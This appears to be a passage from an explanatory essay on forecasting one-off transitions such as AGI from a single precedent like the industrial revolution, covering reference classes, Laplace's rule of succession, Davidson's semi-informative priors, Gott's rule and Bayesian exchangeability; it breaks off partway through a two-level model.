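# Forecasting an Unprecedented Transition from a Single Historical Precedent

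## What it means to forecast from one precedent

Forecasting from a single precedent means using one past event, the precedent, to judge whether something like it will happen again, and what it would look like if it did. People do this when they have too few past cases to forecast in the usual way. An insurer can estimate how many fifty-year-olds will die next year by counting how many died in earlier years. Nobody can do the same for the appearance of a species as intelligent as humans, or for the world economy's escape from thousands of years of near-stagnation, because by the usual account each happened only once. Both are transitions, meaning changes after which the earlier rates or rules of a process no longer hold.

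A simple argument of this kind starts from the industrial revolution. For most of history, people were about as poor as their great-grandparents had been. Then, within a few generations, incomes in the industrialising countries began to climb and kept climbing. So economies can change pace abruptly. Because this happened once, a forecaster using this argument expects it to happen again, and expects the change to be big.

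"Expect it again" is a claim about whether and when a transition will come, while "expect it to be big" is a claim about how fast and how large it would be if it came. The precedent proves that such a change is possible, but that is little help in deciding how probable another one is this century. For speed and size, it supplies one measured example to start from. A forecaster can be confident about either claim while knowing next to nothing about the other. For example, someone might think a second industrial revolution very unlikely but feel fairly sure that it would take decades if it came, or think it nearly certain but have no idea whether it would take five years or fifty.

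Public statements often combine the chance and the shape. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement, released with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote, as quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in far less time. The "may" and the ten years concern the chance, while the comparison of size and speed concerns the shape. The signatories use the industrial revolution as a yardstick and do not infer either the chance or the shape from it. Anton Korinek, one of the economists who organised the statement, added that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas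 AI may give them a few years. He is forecasting that AI will differ from these earlier cases, so they cannot be the basis for his forecast.

### The inside view and the outside view

Much of the vocabulary for this subject goes back to a textbook project in Israel in the 1970s. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked everyone to privately write down how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

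Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox knew of quite a few. He said about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but the ministry never used it.

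The team made its own estimates from the inside view, extrapolating from its plan, the chapters already written and how long those had taken. Fox gave his second answer from the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the case and consulting the record of similar cases. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurs among them, here a 40 percent rate of failure. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the particulars of the case. This team was slightly below average, so its forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate.

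Fox knew how other teams had fared, yet his own written estimate fell within his team's optimistic range because he had never connected that knowledge with what he expected of this team. When he did, he separated the probability of finishing from the time it would take, without being asked to. He gave a 40 percent probability that there would be no book, and estimated seven to ten years if there was one. He could give a range because he knew of several teams. If he had known of only one, which took eight years, he could have estimated eight years but not how much the next team's time might differ.

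The anecdote is very weak evidence that the outside view works. Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. That choice was easy in his own case. In a 2023 interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist, he gave the harder example of predicting how a film will do, where the reference class could be the director's earlier films or films of the same genre. He saw no single answer. He advised trying several classes and thinking harder if they disagree, and he thought the Oxford planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg would say the same.

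### The reference class problem

Different reference classes can give different probabilities for the same case. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn pointed out that any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. For example, to estimate the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, lives to sixty-one, we could use the death rate for Englishmen of fifty or the rate for people with tuberculosis, and the two rates differ. In the twentieth century, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

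Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, put the problem formally. It arises for an individual who belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, when the outcome occurs at different rates in the two. Their illustration is a puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Ten of those present were boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. Did he sneak in? The probability is 99 percent if we class him with the crowd, 10 percent if we class him with the scouts and about 33 percent if we class him with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule would send us to the class of Canadian scouts, but Alfred is its only member, and whether he paid is the thing we want to know. (Taken literally the counts give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers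 where there were only ten, so one person is on both lists, and it can only be him. With rough percentages in place of exact counts, the puzzle stands.)

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem arise under the other leading interpretations of probability, not only when probability is defined as a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medical forecasts for single patients. Treating a forecast as a degree of belief still leaves open which facts about the world should constrain that belief.

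The problem is manageable for most practical forecasts. A life insurer, for example, can accept a looser match to get a larger sample, dropping characteristics until the class is large enough to be useful. But when a transition has happened only once, the narrowest sensible class has one member, which creates two difficulties at once.

A base rate is the number of times an event happened divided by the number of occasions on which it could have happened. A single precedent supplies only the numerator. The forecaster has to choose what to count in the denominator, because the precedent doesn't determine it. One industrial revolution in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began gives a rate of 1 percent per century. One in the roughly 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared gives about 0.03 percent, which is about a thirtieth as high.

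A single case also cannot show how much transitions of its kind differ from one another. The usual formula for estimating this spread from a sample divides by the number of cases minus one, which here is zero, so it gives no estimate. Fox would have had the same problem with only one team to remember.

Roth and Tolbert offer a solution, but only for people who make many predictions. If two statistical models fit the data equally well but disagree about a large group of patients, that group is a reference class. One can wait to see what happens to its members, then discard or correct whichever model got them wrong. Someone forecasting a unique transition has no such group, and the outcome could show which of two forecasts was better only after the forecasts were no longer needed.

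### Bayes' rule and a single case

A forecaster can also use one event to update the probability of a hypothesis with Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence is called the prior.

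Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent prior to the hypothesis that economies take off easily once they have accumulated enough knowledge, and 90 percent to the rival hypothesis that a take-off needs a rare coincidence. Suppose also that at least one take-off by now had a probability of 0.8 if take-offs are easy and 0.2 if they are rare. Then:

The prior odds are 1:9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The posterior odds are therefore 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent.

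One event can change a forecast substantially. Here it tripled the probability of the "easy" hypothesis without requiring a count of cases in a reference class. But a colleague who started at 50 percent would end at 80 on the same evidence, and the rule does not determine which starting point was right. Choosing a prior thus raises the same problem as choosing a reference class. The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 are judgments too. If the precedent was bound to appear in our past under either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change. The 31 percent is the probability that take-offs happen easily. Estimating the chance of another one by some date requires a further step, and estimating its size and speed requires different hypotheses.

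### The three precedents

Three events come up again and again in these arguments.

The evolution of human intelligence is the oldest precedent. Researchers track it mainly through the volume of fossil skulls, a crude proxy. The earliest hominins, the lineage that leads to humans after its split from the chimpanzees, had brains of around 350 millilitres; *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age averaged 1,499, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. That is a fourfold increase in some seven million years. Across the 193 fossils in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, volumes stay near 500 millilitres, not far above those of living great apes, until about two million years ago, then climb steeply in our own genus. Not every branch developed a large brain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the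 mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species that lived on an Indonesian island until perhaps 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 millilitres.

Cumulative culture is learned knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, until it includes things no one could have invented alone. To date its origin, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools across the archaeological record. They compared these with tools made by other primates, by inexperienced modern volunteers and by random flaking, none of which requires accumulated know-how. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports that tools took 1 to 6 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, which is within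 the range of the comparison tools. They then took 4 to 7 steps until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago at the latest. Using a different marker, Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, examined how 103 prehistoric practices must have been taught, and they place the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reviews evidence that tools, diet, brains and language drove one another for more than two million years, so a forecaster who cites intelligence and culture as two precedents may be counting parts of one event twice.

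The industrial revolution is by far the quickest of the three and the best documented. Historians usually date it in Britain from about 1760 to 1840, with other countries following over the next two centuries. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates in *The World Economy* (2001) that average income per person worldwide rose by about half between 1000 and 1820, and then more than eightfold by 1998. That is growth of roughly 0.05 percent a year before 1820 and 1.2 percent after. Incomes would take some 1,400 years to double at the earlier rate and a little under sixty at the later one.

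### Four positions

Forecasters divide into four groups over how to handle events like these. Some take the outside view and widen the reference class until it has enough members to give a base rate, though this brings in cases that resemble the new one less. Bayesians treat the single case as evidence and ask how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. Others take a mechanistic approach, a disciplined form of the inside view, in which they look for what caused the precedent and ask whether that cause is present in the new case. This is also their answer to John Stuart Mill's question of why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion. The fourth group holds that one case supports no usable probability, so a forecaster who has only that should decline to give a number.

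## The outside view: widen the class until it has members

Whether an event looks unique depends partly on how we describe it. The industrial revolution happened once, but it was also a wave of new technology and a sharp rise in economic growth, and the world has seen many of both. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, says that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Nobody had hunted the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony before, but governments had hunted many other fugitives, and a forecaster could ask how often those hunts succeeded.

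People tend to err in the other direction. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2022) describes a "uniqueness bias" that leads planners to see their projects as more unusual than they are. They conclude that they can learn little from other projects, and so they underestimate the risks. Their profession encourages this view. The UK's Association for Project Management, for example, puts "unique" first in its definition of a project. Flyvbjerg replies that a project can be unique to California and still have counterparts elsewhere. Life insurers can likewise estimate risk from data on other people, even though every person is unique.

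A blunter version of the argument concerns predicted revolutions that never came. In 2010 "taw", a contributor to the forum LessWrong, applied it to the singularity, a hoped-for or feared moment when self-improving machines transform the world. People have often believed that a new world, good or evil, was coming, and by taw's count they have been right 0 percent of the time. Taw admitted that the right reference class can be hard to find, but thought that even a poor one beats a guess made without any.

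Starting from a class also helps in practice. As Freitas-Groff notes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), most people struggle to judge probabilities, especially those close to zero or one. Someone without a class to consult will still start from a number, but one based on nothing in particular, such as the 1 percent people use to mean "unlikely".

### Broader classes and averages

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes Flyvbjerg's procedure for applying the outside view to large construction projects. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. This moves the original forecast's best guess toward the class average and widens its range of likely outcomes to match the range in the class.

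Widening the class is especially valuable to a forecaster with only one precedent, because a single case can't show how much outcomes vary between cases. A dozen cases would give a range, but some of that range would come from mixing different kinds of event. If we pool the industrial revolution with the arrival of railways and electricity, we may learn how quickly technologies spread but very little about how quickly economies escape stagnation.

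Instead of choosing one broad class, a forecaster can average over several. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a university forecasting course, asks how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84 percent. Leaving out the presidents who had gone by the same point in their terms raises this to 92 percent. Mortality tables for a man of 78 give 85 percent. The classes differ, but the answers are close enough that the choice hardly matters. (Biden was still president on the date in question.)

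For an unprecedented transition, the answers can be much further apart. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of classes to estimate the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across virtually all cognitive work. Depending on how one combines and interprets the classes, the probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

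The result depends even on the type of average, and nothing in the data determines which type to use. In the class of species that died out because a much more intelligent species arrived, the estimates range from 0 to 67 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.7 percent, but their weighted geometric mean is 0.5 percent, because it multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, which gives small values more influence.

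That class also shows how a single precedent can look like many. It includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and the share of mammals that may still die out. These counts cover many species, but the newcomer is human in every case. Freitas-Groff adjusts some estimates for how exceptional humans are, and also includes the effect of invasive mammals on island birds, which adds other newcomers, though these are not very intelligent.

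### Events that have never happened

If every attempt in a class has failed, dividing successes by attempts gives a probability of zero. This is too confident, because three failures do not prove that a fourth attempt must fail. The usual remedy is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession.

Suppose that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that we have no idea what p is. Laplace represented this ignorance by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any particular p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all the values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same calculation, the probability of n + k failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the latter by the former gives the probability that the next k trials all fail, given that n have failed already:

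(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1), or 1/(n + 2) for a single trial.

After 70 yearly trials with no success, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12 percent. AI research is roughly at this point in 2026, if we count from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that started the field and treat AGI as not yet achieved.

The rule starts from an implausible assumption. Before any trials have taken place, it gives a 50 percent chance of success at the first attempt. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* points out that it would have given even odds that George Washington would resign. Applied to AI in 1956, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and 91 percent within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those numbers, and the 12 percent comes from updating the same starting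 assumption on 70 years without AGI.

Tom Davidson proposed a repair in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He keeps Laplace's machinery but lets the forecaster choose four inputs: the date at which to start counting, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and how firmly to hold that opening estimate. He expresses the firmness as a number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had watched some imaginary trials beforehand. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is:

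1 / (N + n/v)

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule. With one virtual success and any N, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(N + n + k − 1). If the chance on the first trial was 1/300, it falls only to 1/370 after 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 percent. That is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives for the same record.

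So nearly everything depends on the 1/300, which amounts to saying in 1956 that there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years. Davidson arrived at it by consulting four classes:

| Reference class | What it suggested for the first-trial chance | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
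| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

A precedent like the industrial revolution belongs to the class of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed this class had two members, but conceded that it might have none with an impact comparable to AGI's. The mathematical conjectures had the best data but resembled AGI least. He considered all four arguments fairly weak, settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

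The start date matters too, though how much depends on the first-trial chance. Here is the chance of success in the ten years after 2026 for three of the start dates that Davidson considered, counting one trial a year:

| Start of the count | Failures so far | First-trial chance 1/2 (Laplace) | First-trial chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, the industrial revolution | 226 | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
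| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable | 26 | 27.0% | 3.0% |

A forecaster who expects a long wait from the outset learns little from years without success, so the start date makes little difference unless it is very early. Counting from 5000 BC would lower the estimated probability by adding almost seven thousand failures, most of them from centuries in which hardly any technology changed. Davidson therefore tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the period before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials.

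Changing the length of a trial has its oddest effect at the beginning. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 91 percent chance in the first ten years if a trial is one year, 83 percent if it is two years and 99 percent if it is a month. A forecast should not depend on the choice of unit in this way. To fix this, we can first decide how likely success is over some fixed period and then work out the first-trial chance from that. If we switch from years to months but keep the even-odds point at 299 years, the chance of AGI in the next decade remains 2.6 percent.

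Defining a trial by something other than time changes the underlying assumption. Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and then as a 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years ahead would contain many more trials. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computation. After weighting the approaches and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he ended at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

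The number of virtual successes matters less within the range he favoured, but it determines how far failures lower the estimate. Suppose that the first-trial chance is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. The chance falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, but only to 1/105 with ten. A forecaster should choose a high number if the members of the class were all about equally difficult, and a low one if they varied widely. Someone with only one precedent has to estimate that variation by judgment.

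A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which one could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of coin tosses, but he defends the trials as a way to produce a reasonable spread of dates and says the result depends mainly on the inputs. When he tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly probabilities started much lower than in his original model but came within a factor of two of them after a few decades.

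A more serious limitation, which Davidson built in on purpose, is that the framework considers only how much effort has gone into AI and the fact that it has not produced AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems fell so far short. But the calculation gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI in the decade after 2026 whether AI systems have improved enormously since 1956 or not at all. For this reason, Davidson calls the result a prior and expects people to update it.

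### Predicting how long something will last from its age

If we keep shrinking the trials, from years to months to minutes, Laplace's rule turns into a formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived in a different way. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50 percent chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. If he was at the start of that half, the Wall would last another three times its current age, and if he was at the end, another third of its current age. He told a friend that there was a 50 percent chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

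Gott's rule says that something that has lasted T years has a probability of 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least another Y × T years. It therefore has an even chance of at least doubling its age, and a 95 percent chance of lasting between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age longer. Gott applied the rule to Broadway plays, the journal *Nature* and himself. Taking *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old, he estimated with 95 percent confidence that our species will last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

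The rule appeals to someone with one precedent because it requires only a single number and no reference class. If the era of industrial growth is about 200 years old, the rule gives a one in three chance that it ends within another century.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, tested Gott's rule on cases where we already know the answer. In one, you knock at the wrong house and interrupt a woman's fiftieth birthday party. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In another, kidnappers lock you in a room with a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and you wake to find it has run for 20. The rule gives a two-thirds chance that you have at least ten minutes left, although you know you have exactly ten.

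*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains that the mistake is to keep using the argument after learning the age. Of all the phenomena of some kind in progress at a random moment, half are less than halfway through. This is true of the whole collection, before we know how old any particular one is. Once we learn that ours is eight years old, we should look only at those that reach eight. How much longer they last depends on how long things of this kind usually last, and the random timing of the visit adds no further information.

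Gott's rule then gives the right answer only under a peculiar prior, in which the thing is half as likely to last twice as long, whatever length of time we start from. Caves concludes that the rule is appropriate only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. A human life has one, but an era of economic growth may not, so the one-in-three probability is not absurd, though it comes from an assumption of ignorance and not from the 200 years.

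One of Gott's own forecasts shows what a reference class can add. In 1996 he predicted with 95 percent confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would next win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave a 10 percent chance of a win by then. Treating the team as one of thirty major-league clubs gave 26 percent. One title proves little about either method, but considering the other clubs provided a time scale that was missing from the team's losing streak.

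### How similar the cases must be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made the best-known attack on this way of arguing in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), partly in answer to taw. He accepts the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they remembered doing with similar work in the past.

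In such cases, he argues, we are drawing another ball from a barrel that has already given us many similar balls. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another, and the same forces seem to be at work in all of them. A forecast about self-improving AI based on the invention of farming meets none of these conditions. It is an analogy, and the shopping experiments don't support it. Yudkowsky objects even more to using the phrase to end an argument by treating any discussion of how the new case works as a symptom of bias.

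Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing the economist Robin Hanson, who had projected the next jump in economic growth from a handful of earlier growth modes. Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to halt the conversation. He also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. An outside view uses surface features whose value is widely known, while an inside view uses more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought the important question was how well grounded the concepts are. Freitas-Groff gives a simpler answer to the charge of halting conversation, which is that a reference class should start the discussion.

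These replies answer the objection about halting better than the one about the barrel. Even predicting this Christmas from the last one assumes that they are alike, so no sharp line separates a reference class from an analogy. But if similarity comes in degrees, so does the experiments' support for the outside view, and they give very little support for forecasting from a class whose members are the origin of farming and the industrial revolution.

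### Picking the class to suit the conclusion

Yudkowsky named a related problem "reference class tennis". Taw classed the singularity with failed prophecies and concluded that it would not happen, while Hanson classed it with past accelerations of growth and expected another one. To show how easy it is to construct such a class, Yudkowsky offered one containing the origin of life and the origin of human design, which implies that anyone predicting business as usual will look "pathetically overconservative". Because the classes give such different forecasts, someone will be able to claim afterwards, whatever happens, that it belonged in their class.

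In an extreme case, an article on the 2016 American election gave Donald Trump a 3 percent chance of winning after placing him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but could never be president. No member of that class had ever won, because the definition excluded anyone who could.

Defenders of the outside view have several answers. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, which tells the Trump story as a warning, recommends using the simplest classes available, or averaging over so many that no single choice dominates. A commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggests intersecting the rival classes to get a smaller and more relevant one. For an unprecedented transition, intersecting classes has the same problem as Reichenbach's rule. Freitas-Groff thinks the disagreement is informative because it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or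 low number. In his own exercise, giving more weight to what humans did to other animals leads to more worry about AI.

The two classes also list different kinds of things. Taw's contains predictions, nearly all of them false, while Hanson's contains transitions, all of which happened. We can use past predictions to judge how far to trust the next one, but we learn little from them about how often the world changes, since the biggest changes may come without being predicted. Hanson's list shows the size and spacing of past transitions but, like a single precedent, leaves out the cases where a transition could have happened and didn't. The two sides can't settle their dispute partly because they are answering different questions.

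Taw's 0 percent is also too low for Taw's own reference class. If 200 such prophecies had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true. That chance is small, but it may be enough to justify preparing for an event that would transform the world.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complains that "outside view" can now mean almost anything. He has heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. People have even called the same well-known model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. By his rough guess, only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, yet the rest benefit from the credibility that reference classes gained in experiments. He wants people to drop the phrase and say what they are doing.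 Others reply that speakers usually make this clear, and that it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which at least implies that there are several to choose from. *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that it may be "inside-views all the way down" if the choice among them is subjective.

### Why the method works where it does

Stuart Armstrong (2017) argues in *The Outside View isn’t magic* that an outside view, when it succeeds, is a quick way to detect an incomplete model or a biased human. A planner could get a decent forecast of how long the next project will take by running a statistical regression on the size, budget and incentives of many past projects. Comparing that forecast with the planner's own guess would reveal either that the guess had left something out or that the planner, like most people, is an optimist.

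A good enough explanation therefore makes the reference class unnecessary. Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. We know why this happens to test scores, because schools can raise them without teaching children any better and have a reason to. So we can also say when it will not happen, instead of treating the law as a base rate and expecting every target to fail. A central bank can safely steer by national output, whatever class we put it in, because a shoe factory contributes too little to that total for its manager to gain anything by distorting the figures.

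Armstrong is much less impressed by trends that join the evolution of the brain, farming and industry. He argues that they rest on a few selected data points, and that each event already has a local explanation that gives no reason to expect a common pattern. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that changes in how innovations spread might have caused several of the transitions, and said that Armstrong had claimed to have strong reasons without giving them. Armstrong replied that new documents about the industrial revolution would not change anyone's view of the agricultural one. The commenter said that a large enough trove might well do so. If the transitions do have a common cause, pooling them is reasonable, but finding that out requires studying them in detail.

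Armstrong makes an exception for outside views that expose human bias, which can hold across very different subjects and eras because humans are making the judgments in every case. For most of history, doctors were educated and authoritative but useless, which is a reason to want evidence from any confident expert today. Taw's failed prophecies make more sense as this kind of outside view, a record of people who announce new worlds. There are many such people, even when the transition they predict would be the first of its kind. Their record is a reason to discount their confidence that the transition is coming, but we can't use it to estimate how fast or how large the transition would be if they turned out to be right.

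## The Bayesian view: how far one case should move a forecast

A forecaster who cannot find a convincing reference class can still use the precedent. To a Bayesian, even one case is evidence if it was more probable under one hypothesis than under another.

Ignoring a precedent because it is "only one data point" amounts to claiming that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In the earlier example, the industrial revolution raised the probability that take-offs are easy from 10 percent to 31 percent. If no economy had ever taken off, the same assumptions would have lowered it to just under 3 percent. Anyone who would have accepted the reduction must also accept the increase. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes this counterfactual argument about the origin of human culture. The increase may be small, as the astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner found when they asked what life's early start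 on Earth implies about life elsewhere.

Lindley (2000) defends the Bayesian view in *The philosophy of statistics*. He argues that statistics is the study of uncertainty, that uncertainties can be combined only by the rules of probability, and that these probabilities are personal. Two people can therefore follow the rules and still disagree. But neither can dismiss a case just because it is the only one, so they have to decide how much it should move their forecasts.

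### Exchangeability

A precedent is useful to a forecaster only if it is connected to the next case. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, complain that standard statistical methods concentrate on the data and tend to ignore this connection. For example, a doctor may have records of 40 treated patients, but the records alone do not establish that the next patient is like them.

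The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti set out the idea of exchangeability in *La prévision* (1937). Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster who thinks their order carries no information. Such a forecaster considers a 100-fold speed-up followed by a 10-fold one as probable as the same two in the opposite order. The next case is exchangeable with the past ones if the forecaster still thinks order carries no information when that case is added to the set.

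Exchangeable cases are usually not independent. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use the example of drawing balls with replacement from an urn when we do not know how many of the balls are white. Drawing a white ball first does not physically affect the second draw, but it suggests that the urn contains many white balls, so we should think white more probable on the second draw. If we treated the draws as independent, we would learn nothing from the first about the second.

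De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence of cases exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who imagines a two-stage process. The first stage draws a distribution (for the urn, a proportion of white balls) from the forecaster's prior, and the second draws every case independently from that distribution. The two stages describe how the forecaster uses information. The forecaster doesn't have to believe that nature works this way, since the urn's contents are fixed from the start, though unknown.

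Cases can be exchangeable without being identical, though people often confuse the two. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because the records show that they differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that schools can be exchangeable however much they differ. If we know something that distinguishes them, such as their previous results, we can add it to the model.

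Assuming exchangeability has a drawback, because it means ignoring the order of the cases. A commenter on Gelman's post illustrates this with two strings of zeros and ones, one jumbled and the other made up of three zeros, then twelve ones, then nine zeros. A forecaster who assumes exchangeability looks only at the totals, and so can't use the long final run of zeros to predict another zero. Similarly, someone who believes that each transition tends to be faster than the last does not regard transitions as exchangeable, and would have to build the trend into the model.

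As Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti considered exchangeability a personal judgement that presupposes some knowledge of the situation, rather than a default assumption for when we know nothing about how cases differ. He also allowed for weaker versions, which he called partial exchangeability and regarded as a form of analogy. If we toss two coins that look similar but not the same, we may judge the tosses of each coin exchangeable with one another but not with tosses of the other coin. The first coin's record should then have some influence on our forecast for the second, though less than the second coin's own record would. Partial exchangeability probably describes how the industrial revolution relates to a future transition driven by some other technology better than full exchangeability does.

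### A two-level model

De Finetti's two stages give a model for forecasting the next transition from one precedent. The numbers below are invented for illustration and concern only the size of the next transition, not its probability.

Suppose the precedent made some process 100 times faster. Speed-ups multiply, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, where no change is 0, a 10-fold speed-up is 1 and a 100-fold speed-up is 2.

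At the lower level, each transition has a log speed-up, x, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation τ, the between-case spread. About two thirds of transitions fall within a factor of 3 of the typical one if τ is 0.5, and within a factor of 100 if τ is 2.

The upper level describes the forecaster's uncertainty about μ. In this example, the prior for μ is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before considering the precedent, this forecaster has no idea whether transitions of this kind typically speed things up or slow them down, and thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the typical change is less than 10-fold in either direction.

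Then we observe one transition, with x = 2. Bayes' rule gives a new distribution for μ, whose mean is a compromise between the prior's 0 and the observed 2:

mean of μ = 2 × 1 / (1 + τ²)

variance of μ = τ² / (1 + τ²)

The weight on the precedent is 1/(1 + τ²). It is close to 1 if transitions are very similar, because any one of them is then near the average, and close to 0 if they vary enormously.

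The next transition will not be exactly average, so to forecast it we have to add the between-case variance to our remaining uncertainty about μ:

variance of the next case = τ² / (1 + τ²) + τ²

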